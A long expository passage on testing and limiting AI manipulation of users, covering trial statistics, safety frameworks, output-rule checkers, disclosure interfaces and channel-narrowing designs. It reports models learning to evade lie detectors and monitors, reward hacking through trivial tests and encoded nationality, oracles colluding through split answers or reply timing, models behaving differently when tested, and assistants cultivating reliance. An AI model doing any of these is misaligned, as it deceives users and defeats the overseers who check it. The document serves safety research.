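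The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. The strategy based on facts was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, where it added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. These correlations are very imprecise because there were so few conditions. By a standard approximation, the first could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

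Opinions also moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The savings assistant could therefore pass a trial that measured only belief, because the saver's belief in fund A stays below 0.9, even if the assistant talks the saver into putting everything they own into the fund.

### No harm among 10,101 people

Trials are good at measuring common effects and poor at ruling out rare ones. Suppose that n people use a system, each with the same chance p of serious harm. The probability that none of them is harmed is (1 − p)^n. If the trial sees no harm, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

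p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For the 10,101 participants in the Google DeepMind study, the bound is about 300 per million, which would be some 350,000 people in a service with 1.2 billion weekly users. But 3,289 of them only read cards. For the 6,812 who talked to Gemini, the bound would be about 440 per million, or 528,000 people. A trial of this size can't show whether the true number is zero or half a million.

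Larger trials help slowly. If 76,977 people used a system without serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 39 per million, or about 47,000 of 1.2 billion users. Lowering the bound to one per million would take about 3 million participants, and would still allow for 1,200 harmed users.

The calculation also assumes that any harm would be obvious and clearly due to the system. But people make ruinous financial decisions without AI too, so researchers have to compare people who use the system with people who don't. Suppose 1% of people make such a decision in a given month without an assistant, and 1.1% do with it. A trial would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among 1.2 billion users, the assistant would cause 1.2 million extra ruinous decisions a month.

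A company could get these numbers from a gradual release. If n users have come to no harm, the risk to each new user is probably at most 3/n, so adding 10n new users should harm at most about 30 people, whatever n is. Going from 10,000 users to 1.2 billion takes about five such steps. This is much safer than releasing the system to everybody at once, but it works only if harm appears quickly and the people harmed notice and report it.

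### What paid volunteers cannot show

Researchers cannot ethically expose people to serious harm to see how often it happens. Akbulut and colleagues use small stakes as an indicator instead, but predicting the loss of a pension from results about a $1 bonus requires a theory of how people behave when the stakes are high. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that signing a petition takes little effort, and that their results may not carry over to decisions about vaccination or diet.

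The trials are also short. Conversations in the 2026 petition experiments lasted seven minutes on average, while the delusional spirals described earlier developed over weeks. The one-month follow-up in 2025 measured how long the effect of a conversation lasts, not the effect of a month of conversations.

Paid volunteers differ from ordinary users in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They may read arguments they would stop reading at home, so a trial can exaggerate a system's influence. But the 2025 experiments admitted only adults fluent in English who passed a writing test, which probably excluded many of the people most at risk. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing.

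A result may also stop holding when the model changes. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The researchers attribute this to differences in training after the initial stage. They estimate that using ten times the computing power of the largest existing models to train a new one would add only 1.6 points. So an update that a company regards as minor can change persuasiveness more than a new generation of models would. People outside the company can also make a model more persuasive. The researchers raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9 by training a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

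Finally, a model may behave differently in a trial. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that recognised that it was talking to paid volunteers could be more careful with them than with customers.

### From trial results to thresholds

Developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and some compare trial results with a threshold set in advance. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The definition contains no numbers, and Google DeepMind describes it as exploratory.

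The company also sets an alert threshold, which a model should cross before it reaches the critical level. A model that crosses it gets a closer analysis and a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but the company may instead adjust the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. Version 3.1 adds lower levels for significant but not severe harm, though not for manipulation.

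Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how a trial contributed to a release decision. Of 610 people in the UK, 421 talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures, but it did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results "did not near alert thresholds", which the report does not specify. Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This had little effect on the decision, because the framework focuses on harmful outcomes and the company saw no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective.

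A trial of this size can detect little beyond a model that is dramatically better at changing minds, which is roughly what the critical level describes. If none of the 421 people had come to serious harm, the upper bound on the risk would still be 0.7%, or 8.5 million people in a service with 1.2 billion users. The comparison with the previous model is also weak. If one model gets 40% of people to take the intended action, a trial with 421 people per model will usually miss an improvement of less than about 6 percentage points in the next. Several models in a row could each be 5 points more effective than the last without a significant difference appearing, and the unpublished alert threshold would be the only safeguard.

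Outsiders have little chance to check such decisions. In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the lower levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement. The framework does not specify when outside experts must be involved or who can block a release. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Other developers have also begun to test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a manipulation assessment under the company's own framework, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory counts persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

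In Europe, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again until it is acceptable. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, adds that they must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. The developer judges what is acceptable, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

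The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for evaluations throughout a model's life, but it does not cover the systems that other companies build on these models. The chapter therefore does not apply to a bank that turns such a model into a savings assistant, although the ban in Article 5 does.

How to test for manipulation is still unsettled. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which companies that had signed the code discussed how to define realistic scenarios for such tests. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at their next meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Commission's AI Office raised the idea of complementing pre-release tests with data from real-world use. Such data could cover the months of use and the unusual users that trials miss, but only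 after those users have been exposed to the system.

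## Can rules about what a system says replace guarantees about effects?

Trials reveal rare harm only after many people have used a system. A rule about what the system says can work earlier, because a checker can apply it to each reply before anyone reads it. Five obvious candidates are bans on false statements, on manipulative techniques from an agreed list, and on using personal data to tailor arguments, and requirements to present balanced evidence and to disclose attempts to influence. None of these rules limits how much people change without a further assumption about people. But for those who think manipulation is wrong whatever its result, a rule about conduct can be the goal itself.

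### From a rule to a limit on effects

Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that no user's belief moves more than a distance B from its reference path. An output-level rule, R, is enough if two claims are true:

1. Every reply the system can send obeys R.
2. Nobody moves by more than B after reading replies that obey R.

The first claim concerns only the system, so a verifier can work on it without predicting anyone's reaction. The second is a bridging claim, which connects the rule to the effect. It is also a worst-case human model, since it allows any reaction to a permitted reply that moves the person no further than B. A developer who uses an output-level rule still needs a human model, but to choose the rule rather than to check the system.

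The advantage of this approach is that the bridging claim isn't about any particular system, so researchers could test it once for each rule, and every company that followed the rule could use the result.

However, the bridging claim is false for the simplest versions of all five rules, for any useful B. For each rule, one reply that obeys it and still misleads someone is enough to show this.

| Rule | What a checker needs | A case that obeys the rule and still misleads |
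|---|---|---|
| No false statements | Knowledge of the facts | "Nobody has ever lost money in fund A", when the fund opened last week |
| No listed techniques | An agreed definition of each technique | Recommending fund A only late at night, when the saver is tired |
| Disclosure | Knowledge of the system's aims and tactics | "I earn commission on fund A", followed by the usual sales pitch |
| Balanced evidence | A list of the relevant facts and how strong each one is | One fact for each fund, when nine of the ten known facts favour fund A |
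| No personal data | Control over what the system can read | The same scare story for every user |

These rules can still prevent a lot of harm. A ban on lies, for instance, would stop the invented deadline, but it would not establish any value of B.

### How reliable the checkers are

False statements are the easiest to check when the facts are at hand. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, count a reply as a lie only if it contradicts information given earlier in the conversation. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant says no, although according to its log the app had shown unsuitable content to children. A language model judging such replies agreed with human labels 91% of the time. A detector that reads the AI model's internal activity caught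 35% of lies when no false alarms were allowed, and 99.8% when the false-alarm rate was allowed to reach 25%.

Few conversations come with a log that a checker could use to establish what is true. It could look up fund A's fees, but not whether fund A suits a cautious saver. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the assistant from the earlier example, which sends five true facts out of ten.

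A ban on manipulative techniques needs a list of them. El-Sayed and colleagues group the features that help an AI persuade under six mechanisms: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies such as threats and gaslighting, and changes to how choices are presented, such as decoy options and cherry-picking. They describe the list as a starting point, and it can't be used as a ban as it stands because it includes politeness. A checker would have to judge when ordinary friendliness becomes a means of pressure.

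More precise definitions help, but applying some of them requires more than the transcript. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour, gives rules for identifying 15 strategies. A model counts as "doubling down" only if it refuses in its reply to admit a mistake and also planned, in its private reasoning, not to compromise. A checker that sees only the reply cannot test the second condition.

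The measured error rates are high. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tests detectors on sales conversations in which an AI targets customers' vulnerabilities. Detectors that count words were right about 64% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa-large, was right 75% to 80% of the time on replies from three of the AI models tested.

People also disagree about what counts as a manipulative tactic. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had two researchers label the tactics in 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot. The researchers' agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. A better model might match one of the researchers, but it could not match both where they disagreed.

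Researchers also cannot use their own instructions as the correct labels. *AI Watchdog* (2026) scripted which turns of a conversation should contain a manipulative pattern. Human coders found the intended pattern in 88% of those turns, and a manipulative pattern in 2% of the turns that were supposed to be neutral. If researchers had trained a detector on the script, about one in eight of the examples labeled manipulative would have had the wrong label.

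#### Balance and personal data

Checking a reply for balance requires a list of the relevant facts, to detect what the reply leaves out. It also requires a definition of balance, because giving both sides equal space can mislead. If nine of ten known facts favour fund A, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the tenth is equally strong evidence against it, a Bayesian saver who starts at even odds and hears all ten should reach odds of 256 to 1, or a belief of 0.996. If the assistant gives one fact for each side, the saver stays at 0.5.

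Suppose instead that there are five facts on each side and the assistant sends all ten. The saver should stay at 0.5. But if the saver already likes fund A, they may react to favourable facts with a responsiveness of 1.5 and to unfavourable ones with 1. The final odds are then

2^(5 × 1.5 − 5 × 1) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

and the belief is 0.85, although the evidence was complete and evenly split. To keep the belief within 0.1 of where it started, the two responsivenesses could differ by no more than about 0.12. Even the best version of the balance rule therefore needs a bridging claim about how evenly people weigh evidence.

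The rule on personal data is the easiest to enforce, at least partly. A company can withhold the user's profile from the assistant, and an auditor can confirm this without reading any conversations. But people reveal a great deal as they talk, and the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to recognise gullible users from such cues. The rule would also prevent some good advice. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, and they class giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break as rational persuasion. They also count unintelligible jargon as manipulation, so an assistant forbidden to adapt to its listener would sometimes have to break either that rule or the one against jargon.

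### Telling people that they are being manipulated

Smith and colleagues tested the disclosure rule on people. Their interface, DISARM, labels manipulative tactics during a conversation. 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic they were unsure about and sent it at least seven messages. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion, such as taking high risks with their money.

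After the third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Users could click to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible hidden aim. The other 250 talked to the same AI without disclosures.

People who saw no disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's position, and people who saw them moved 3.3. This is a large protective effect, but it does not limit how far any one user moves. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.0 points without disclosures and 22.6 with them. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 23% of the people who saw disclosures still moved at least 20 points towards the AI's position, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Some of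 this spread must come from people using the rating scale inconsistently, so the real shares are probably lower.

Many users noticed the problem but did little about it. People who saw the disclosures continued the conversation with no sign of resistance in 40.5% of their messages, and challenged the AI's motives in only 4.6%. The disclosures lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics more than they lowered their intention to act on its advice.

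The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether disclosures make people resist manipulation or just distrust whatever the AI tells them. If they just cause distrust, disclosures would also lead a saver to dismiss accurate reports about fund A. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the interface caused the effect, and the opening warning may account for much of it.

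The labels were also unusually good. Because the text classifier had failed, the researchers had the AI choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would not supply this information. Smith and colleagues warn that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system. They cite earlier studies in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt more pressure to follow the advice.

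### Training against the checker

A checker that works well on ordinary replies may fail once developers train a system to satisfy it, because the training favours manipulation that the checker misses. This is another case of Goodhart's law, like training against a simulated saver, which favours the messages that the simulation underrates.

Cundy and Gleave studied how this happens with lies. They used a lie detector to help label training data, with a reward of 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

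2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than the reward for honesty whenever t is above one third. A detector that catches 90% of lies should therefore make lying a bad strategy. But a model that discovers a kind of lie the detector never catches earns 2 every time, however high t is for other lies.

In the researchers' experiments, when the training method let models try out their own replies, some learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Models trained only on a fixed set of example replies, which gave them little chance to explore, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. The main experiments used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger one might learn to evade a detector more easily.

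Later work is also mixed. *hacktrace* (2026), which trains a monitor to detect cheating on programming tasks, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to evade monitors, and that models can get around defences that read their internal activity. But *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that penalising a model for relying on a "sycophancy direction", a pattern in its internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers, kept it from becoming more sycophantic. Filtering the training data did not, and neither did penalising individual answers. The model kept the other benefits of its training, and the researchers could still detect sycophancy inside it after refitting their probe.

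Very few of the training examples looked sycophantic on their own, which suggests that the model learned sycophancy from the data as a whole. Similarly, a rule that checks one reply at a time could pass every reply from an assistant that always leans a little towards what the user wants to hear.

A developer could keep the checker out of training and use it only to test the finished system. This helps, but if the developer revises the system after each failed test, the revisions gradually adapt it to the checker too.

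### If manipulation is wrong whatever its result

Many philosophers would reject the assumption so far that a rule about outputs is a stand-in for a limit on effects. El-Sayed and colleagues draw on Robert Noggle, who discusses manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it is wrong in itself, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh this. On this view, manipulation is wrong because it fails to engage a person's capacity to deliberate and so fails to respect their autonomy. El-Sayed and colleagues also quote Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

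On this view, an assistant that invents a deadline wrongs the customer even if the customer ignores it. Perjury works similarly, since a witness who lies in court can be convicted even if no juror believed the lie, and the court doesn't need a model of the jury to convict. A rule against inventing deadlines is then the specification itself rather than a proxy for effects on the customer, so the finding that manipulative cues don't reliably predict effects is no objection to it.

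El-Sayed and colleagues give further reasons to regulate the process. People agree more that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are harmful, and outcomes are harder to control because they have many other causes. They also argue that manipulation is likely to lead to bad outcomes because it makes people choose less well. This last argument is a bridging claim, but it is too weak to support a guarantee.

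The main objection is that the same words can manipulate one person and inform another. Suppose a system truthfully says that fund A closes to new investors on Friday. An organised saver will find this useful, but an anxious one may panic and stop comparing funds. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation refers to the person's own vulnerabilities, and El-Sayed and colleagues count an output as manipulative only if it is likely to damage the person's decision-making. Applying either definition requires knowing something about the person.

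One answer is a rule about how the assistant chooses its words. Mentioning the Friday deadline is manipulative if the assistant does so because the saver is anxious. An auditor could test the assistant on pairs of users who differ only in signs of anxiety, and check whether it puts more pressure on the anxious one. The auditor would still have to know which traits make people vulnerable and distinguish extra pressure from extra reassurance, but this requires much less than predicting how far each user's belief will move.

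The two philosophical accounts also differ from some others on whether manipulation must be covert. If it must, as Susser and colleagues hold, a tactic that DISARM has labelled and explained may no longer count as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Klenk disputes this requirement. The experiment gives Klenk some support, since people who had seen the labels still moved slightly towards the AI's position on average.

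A rule about how a system behaves would be enough to comply with part of the AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) covers only systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, so a developer who could prove that its system never uses them would not need to forecast distorted behaviour or harm. The proof would not help with Article 5(1)(b), which applies regardless of technique. It also would not protect someone who develops an eating disorder after receiving honest diet advice.

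### How developers word the ban

The leading developers' published rules for their models mostly follow the process view. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Claude may share evidence, give arguments and appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It must not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The ban on deception covers technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implication, so it would rule out the boast about the week-old fund and the selection of five favourable facts.

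These rules are stricter than a ban on false statements, and so harder to check. Anthropic says that Claude should never *try* to create a false impression, so the rule is partly about the model's aims. An auditor with only a transcript can't always tell whether a one-sided answer was an attempt to mislead or a poor summary. The rules cover only Claude's own assertions. Separate principles on avoiding harm govern whether it may help one person manipulate another.

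Anthropic asks Claude to avoid manipulation, and also to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could have an outsized effect on society. Anthropic does not set a numerical limit on this collective influence.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, sets a red line against using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 revision left the red lines unchanged. The revision organises the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,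 choose and act for themselves.

The new version also addresses a problem with judging influence by what a person would endorse on reflection. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that an assistant undermines people's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. It may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. Under this rule, an assistant could use a model of the user to choose what to mention, but not to decide for them.

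Published rules don't guarantee behaviour. Anthropic concedes in the introduction to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against their developers' own rules. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average compliance, at 84%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

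## Can a narrower channel limit how far a system influences people?

Every content rule in the previous section needs a checker that can tell what a message means or how it works. A developer could avoid needing one by restricting the system itself, either by cutting the number of different answers it can give or by training it so that it gains nothing by changing anyone. Both restrictions make some kinds of manipulation harder, but neither limits how far a person's belief can move unless somebody also supplies a number that describes the person.

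### One correct answer, one bit

Ammann sets out the basic argument in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Suppose an AI must solve a formally specified problem, and the verifier demands proof that the solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, a choice that carries at most one bit of information. Even a very clever system cannot hide a message in its answer, because it cannot choose the wording.

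Most problems have more than one correct answer, but a developer can often rule out the extra ones. For example, ten fund names can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, enough to encode nearly 22 bits. Requiring alphabetical order leaves only one. Where no such rule exists, Ammann suggests giving up some rigour and capping the entropy of the system's choice, meaning the average amount of information it contains.

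A system that can send k bits has at most 2^k different outputs, so it can steer between at most 2^k outcomes. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this to a filter that passes D approved messages and replaces everything else with a single refusal. The filter lets through log2(D + 1) bits, which is 3 bits for seven approved messages.

The bound also limits how likely the system can make a bad outcome. Suppose that picking one of the 2^k outputs at random would lead to disaster with probability p. The worst output leads to disaster with probability at most 2^k × p, because a random pick has a 1 in 2^k chance of choosing it. With 3 bits and a p of one in a million, that is at most eight in a million. But p depends on how people react to the outputs, so someone still has to estimate it.

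Bits also add up over repeated questions. At one bit per question, 20 questions allow about a million different sequences of answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses this problem for oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. Suppose 5 bits is the longest message anyone trusts, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. A developer might ask two oracles for half of the answer each. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the two oracles can cooperate to deliver a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each answer checked, and each oracle rewarded and shut down, before the next question.

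The limit covers only the channels that people count. A commenter under Ammann's post points out that an AI could also send information by answering some questions faster than others. If it can choose in which second of a minute to reply, it can send almost 6 more bits.

### How much one "yes" can do

Capping the number of bits a system can send limits how many effects it can choose between, but not how large each effect is. Suppose the saver from the earlier example asks whether fund A is better, and the assistant can reply only "yes" or "no", which is one bit. The saver believes the assistant is 99% reliable, meaning it says "yes" 99% of the time if A is better and 1% of the time if it isn't. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 99 and raises the saver's belief that A is better from 0.5 to 0.99, past the limit of 0.9. A "no" lowers it to 0.01.

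The economics paper *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) analyses a sender limited to k messages, as with credit ratings, hygiene scores or school grades. The sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing between the messages, and the receiver knows this rule and updates by Bayes' rule. If the receiver has only two actions, such as buying or not buying, two messages are as good for the sender as an unlimited number. For more complicated decisions extra messages help, but the gain from adding one to k messages is at most 2/(k − 1) of what the sender already gets. Going from 21 messages to 22 adds no more than 10%.

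A system can influence people even through a channel that carries less than one bit per decision. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) gives an example in which a firm has many projects, half of them good, and investors approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure that it is good. With one message per project, the firm can call every good project good and one in seven of the bad ones too. Investors then approve 57.1% of the projects, though they know exactly what the firm is doing. With half as many messages as projects, the firm can make each message depend on many projects at once and still get close to 51.9% approved, about a tenth fewer.

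### A budget for influence

To limit the size of an effect, a developer has to count the strength of the evidence. In the savings example, the odds after n messages are L^(c × n), and they must not exceed 9. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

c × n × log2 L ≤ log2 9 ≈ 3.17

If the messages differ in strength, the total is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of their strengths instead of n × log2 L. These bits measure how much a message counts as evidence for the saver, rather than how many messages the assistant could have sent. The "yes" from the 99% reliable source is one bit as a choice between two answers but 6.6 bits as evidence, more than twice the budget.

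| Largest responsiveness, c | Evidence allowed in total | Most reliable single "yes" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 bits | 90% |
| 1.5 | 2.11 bits | 81% |
| 4 | 0.79 bits | 63% |

The rule therefore still depends on a fact about people, the largest c among those it protects. The reliability in the last column also depends on people, because it is the reliability the saver believes the assistant has. If an assistant is 99% reliable, its developer could meet this budget only by making savers think it is less reliable, which would itself be deception.

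The budget also has to cover more than one day. A saver whose confidence reached 0.889 yesterday has 0.17 bits left today, and one who starts at 0.95 is over the budget before the assistant sends anything.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, explains why checking individual messages once, before launch, cannot replace a limit on the whole relationship. In Oberman's model, some share of a person's behaviour follows the assistant's advice, and the assistant can raise that share. In each round, it either answers as helpfully as it can or "cultivates" reliance with a reply that is more engaging but slightly less useful. The assistant earns more approval from users who rely on it more.

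In Oberman's example, a cultivating reply loses 0.1 of approval now. It raises reliance by 0.01 at first, which adds 0.01 to the reward in every later round, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, cultivating in the first round gains 0.097 in later rounds, less than the 0.1 it loses. In a session of 16, it gains 0.102. The best policy for the assistant is therefore never to cultivate in 15-round sessions but to do so in 16-round ones, even though the reward and the available messages are the same. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a safety test in short sessions can miss an incentive that appears in slightly longer ones.

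Oberman compares two remedies. Resetting reliance to zero every 15 rounds removes the incentive to cultivate reliance. In practice, though, a company can't reset a user's habit of trusting the assistant by wiping the assistant's memory. A cap on reliance limits how much the person can lose. With the same 5% discount, a cap of 1% lets a person secure at least 80% of the best they could achieve alone, while a cap of 5% guarantees nothing. Enforcing a cap would require measuring how much of each user's behaviour follows the advice. Neither remedy restores what the person has already lost, such as money moved on bad advice, and both also reduce good influence.

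### Taking away the reason to influence

Other designs leave the channel wide and change what the system earns its reward for, so that moving a person gains it nothing.

#### Forecasts that nobody reads

An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts can earn the reward by making its forecasts come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 invented companies. If nobody sees the forecast, a company makes a fixed profit, say 6. If the public sees it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. An AI rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but publishing it would have raised the profit by 4.5.

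A counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to influence people through its answers. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for how well the answer matched what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, so it does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to do this. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, while its public forecasts stayed wrong because people reacted to them.

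*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the general reason. The oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world because the state of that world no longer affects its reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the model that the system plans with, so people always get the real answers.

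The design works only for questions that an automatic system can score. An oracle could forecast the price of fund A in a year's time, but "Should I move my savings?" has no outcome to score. The oracle could usefully forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if someone gives the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. The forecasts also describe what would happen if nobody saw them, which is what people want from a warning but is less useful to someone who needs to know what will really happen.

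#### Rewards that ignore changes in the person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call some parts of the world delicate, such as a user's political beliefs. It is hard to say what these should be, and easy to do harm by manipulating them on purpose. The paper proposes calculating the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

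In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the value of pushing as if the person would still be on the path afterwards, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, responding to a change it had no reason to cause.

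The researchers also simulated a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The simplest version, which freezes preferences at their starting values in the calculation, did almost as well as one that simulated a reference path. Removing an incentive may therefore work with a much cruder human model than limiting an effect requires.

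#### Short horizons with an overseer

A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to flatter a saver on Monday to sell them a fund on Friday. But a short horizon alone can favour clickbait, as the work on changing preferences showed. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a method from Google DeepMind, adds foresight by having an overseer score each step for how useful it seems for the future. The system learns from that score, not from later outcomes.

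They tested MONA on tasks in which a system can cheat by using an early step to make a later reward easier to get. In one, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program that must pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. With MONA, it got a lower reward in training, but its programs did better on thorough tests it had not seen. In another, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them. Ordinary training taught it to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, and MONA did not.

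None of these experiments involved influencing a person, and MONA prevents only cheating that takes several steps. The paper says that it can't cure sycophancy within a single reply, and that a system trained this way still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. If users give it, the system is rewarded immediately for flattering them. If an independent overseer gives it, the overseer needs a model of the human to foresee what a message will do to the saver. Letting the overseer watch the results instead would not help, because cheating returned in the loan task when approval depended on outcomes.

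A good overseer may also be hard to build. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined a third task, a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the published data, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, they never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, agents in the best version still never cheated, but they did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs were very short, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

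#### Influence without a motive

A system can change people without any incentive to do so. In the recommender simulation, preferences drifted even when the recommender chose at random, because users came to like whatever they saw. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm. One example can show that it is unstable, but they regard proving stability as an open challenge. For the saver, this would mean proving that ordinary, well-meant messages never push a belief past 0.9, which is the original problem. An honest oracle with no incentive to influence the saver still breaks that limit when it reports a 99% chance that A is better.

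Removing the motive still helps a good deal. A system that gains nothing from influence has no reason to search for messages whose effect a learned human model underestimates, so tests on ordinary conversations become better evidence about its later behaviour. Removing the motive also resolves most of the problem for anyone who thinks manipulation requires an intention. However, a motive can come from something other than the training reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that a model may have acquired a character that pursues such strategies anyway.

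### Which uses can bear the limits

The table shows how much choice a system has with some kinds of answer, assuming that it can also decline to answer. The last row is for a reply in which ten different words would fit at each place.

| Task | What reaches a person | Choice left to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a given theorem | "Proved" or no answer | 1 bit |
| Sort a patient into one of five categories | A category | 2.6 bits |
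| Forecast a probability | A whole percentage | 6.7 bits |
| Give advice | A reply of 100 words | 332 bits |

Narrowing the channel works best for proofs, because a mathematician who only needs to know that a theorem is true can read the checker's verdict without reading the proof. It works nearly as well for code. Many programs usually meet the same specification, but a computer can run the one it is given without anyone reading it. The specification then has to cover whatever the program shows its users. Menus and forecasts also work, provided that people don't trust them so much that one answer decides everything.

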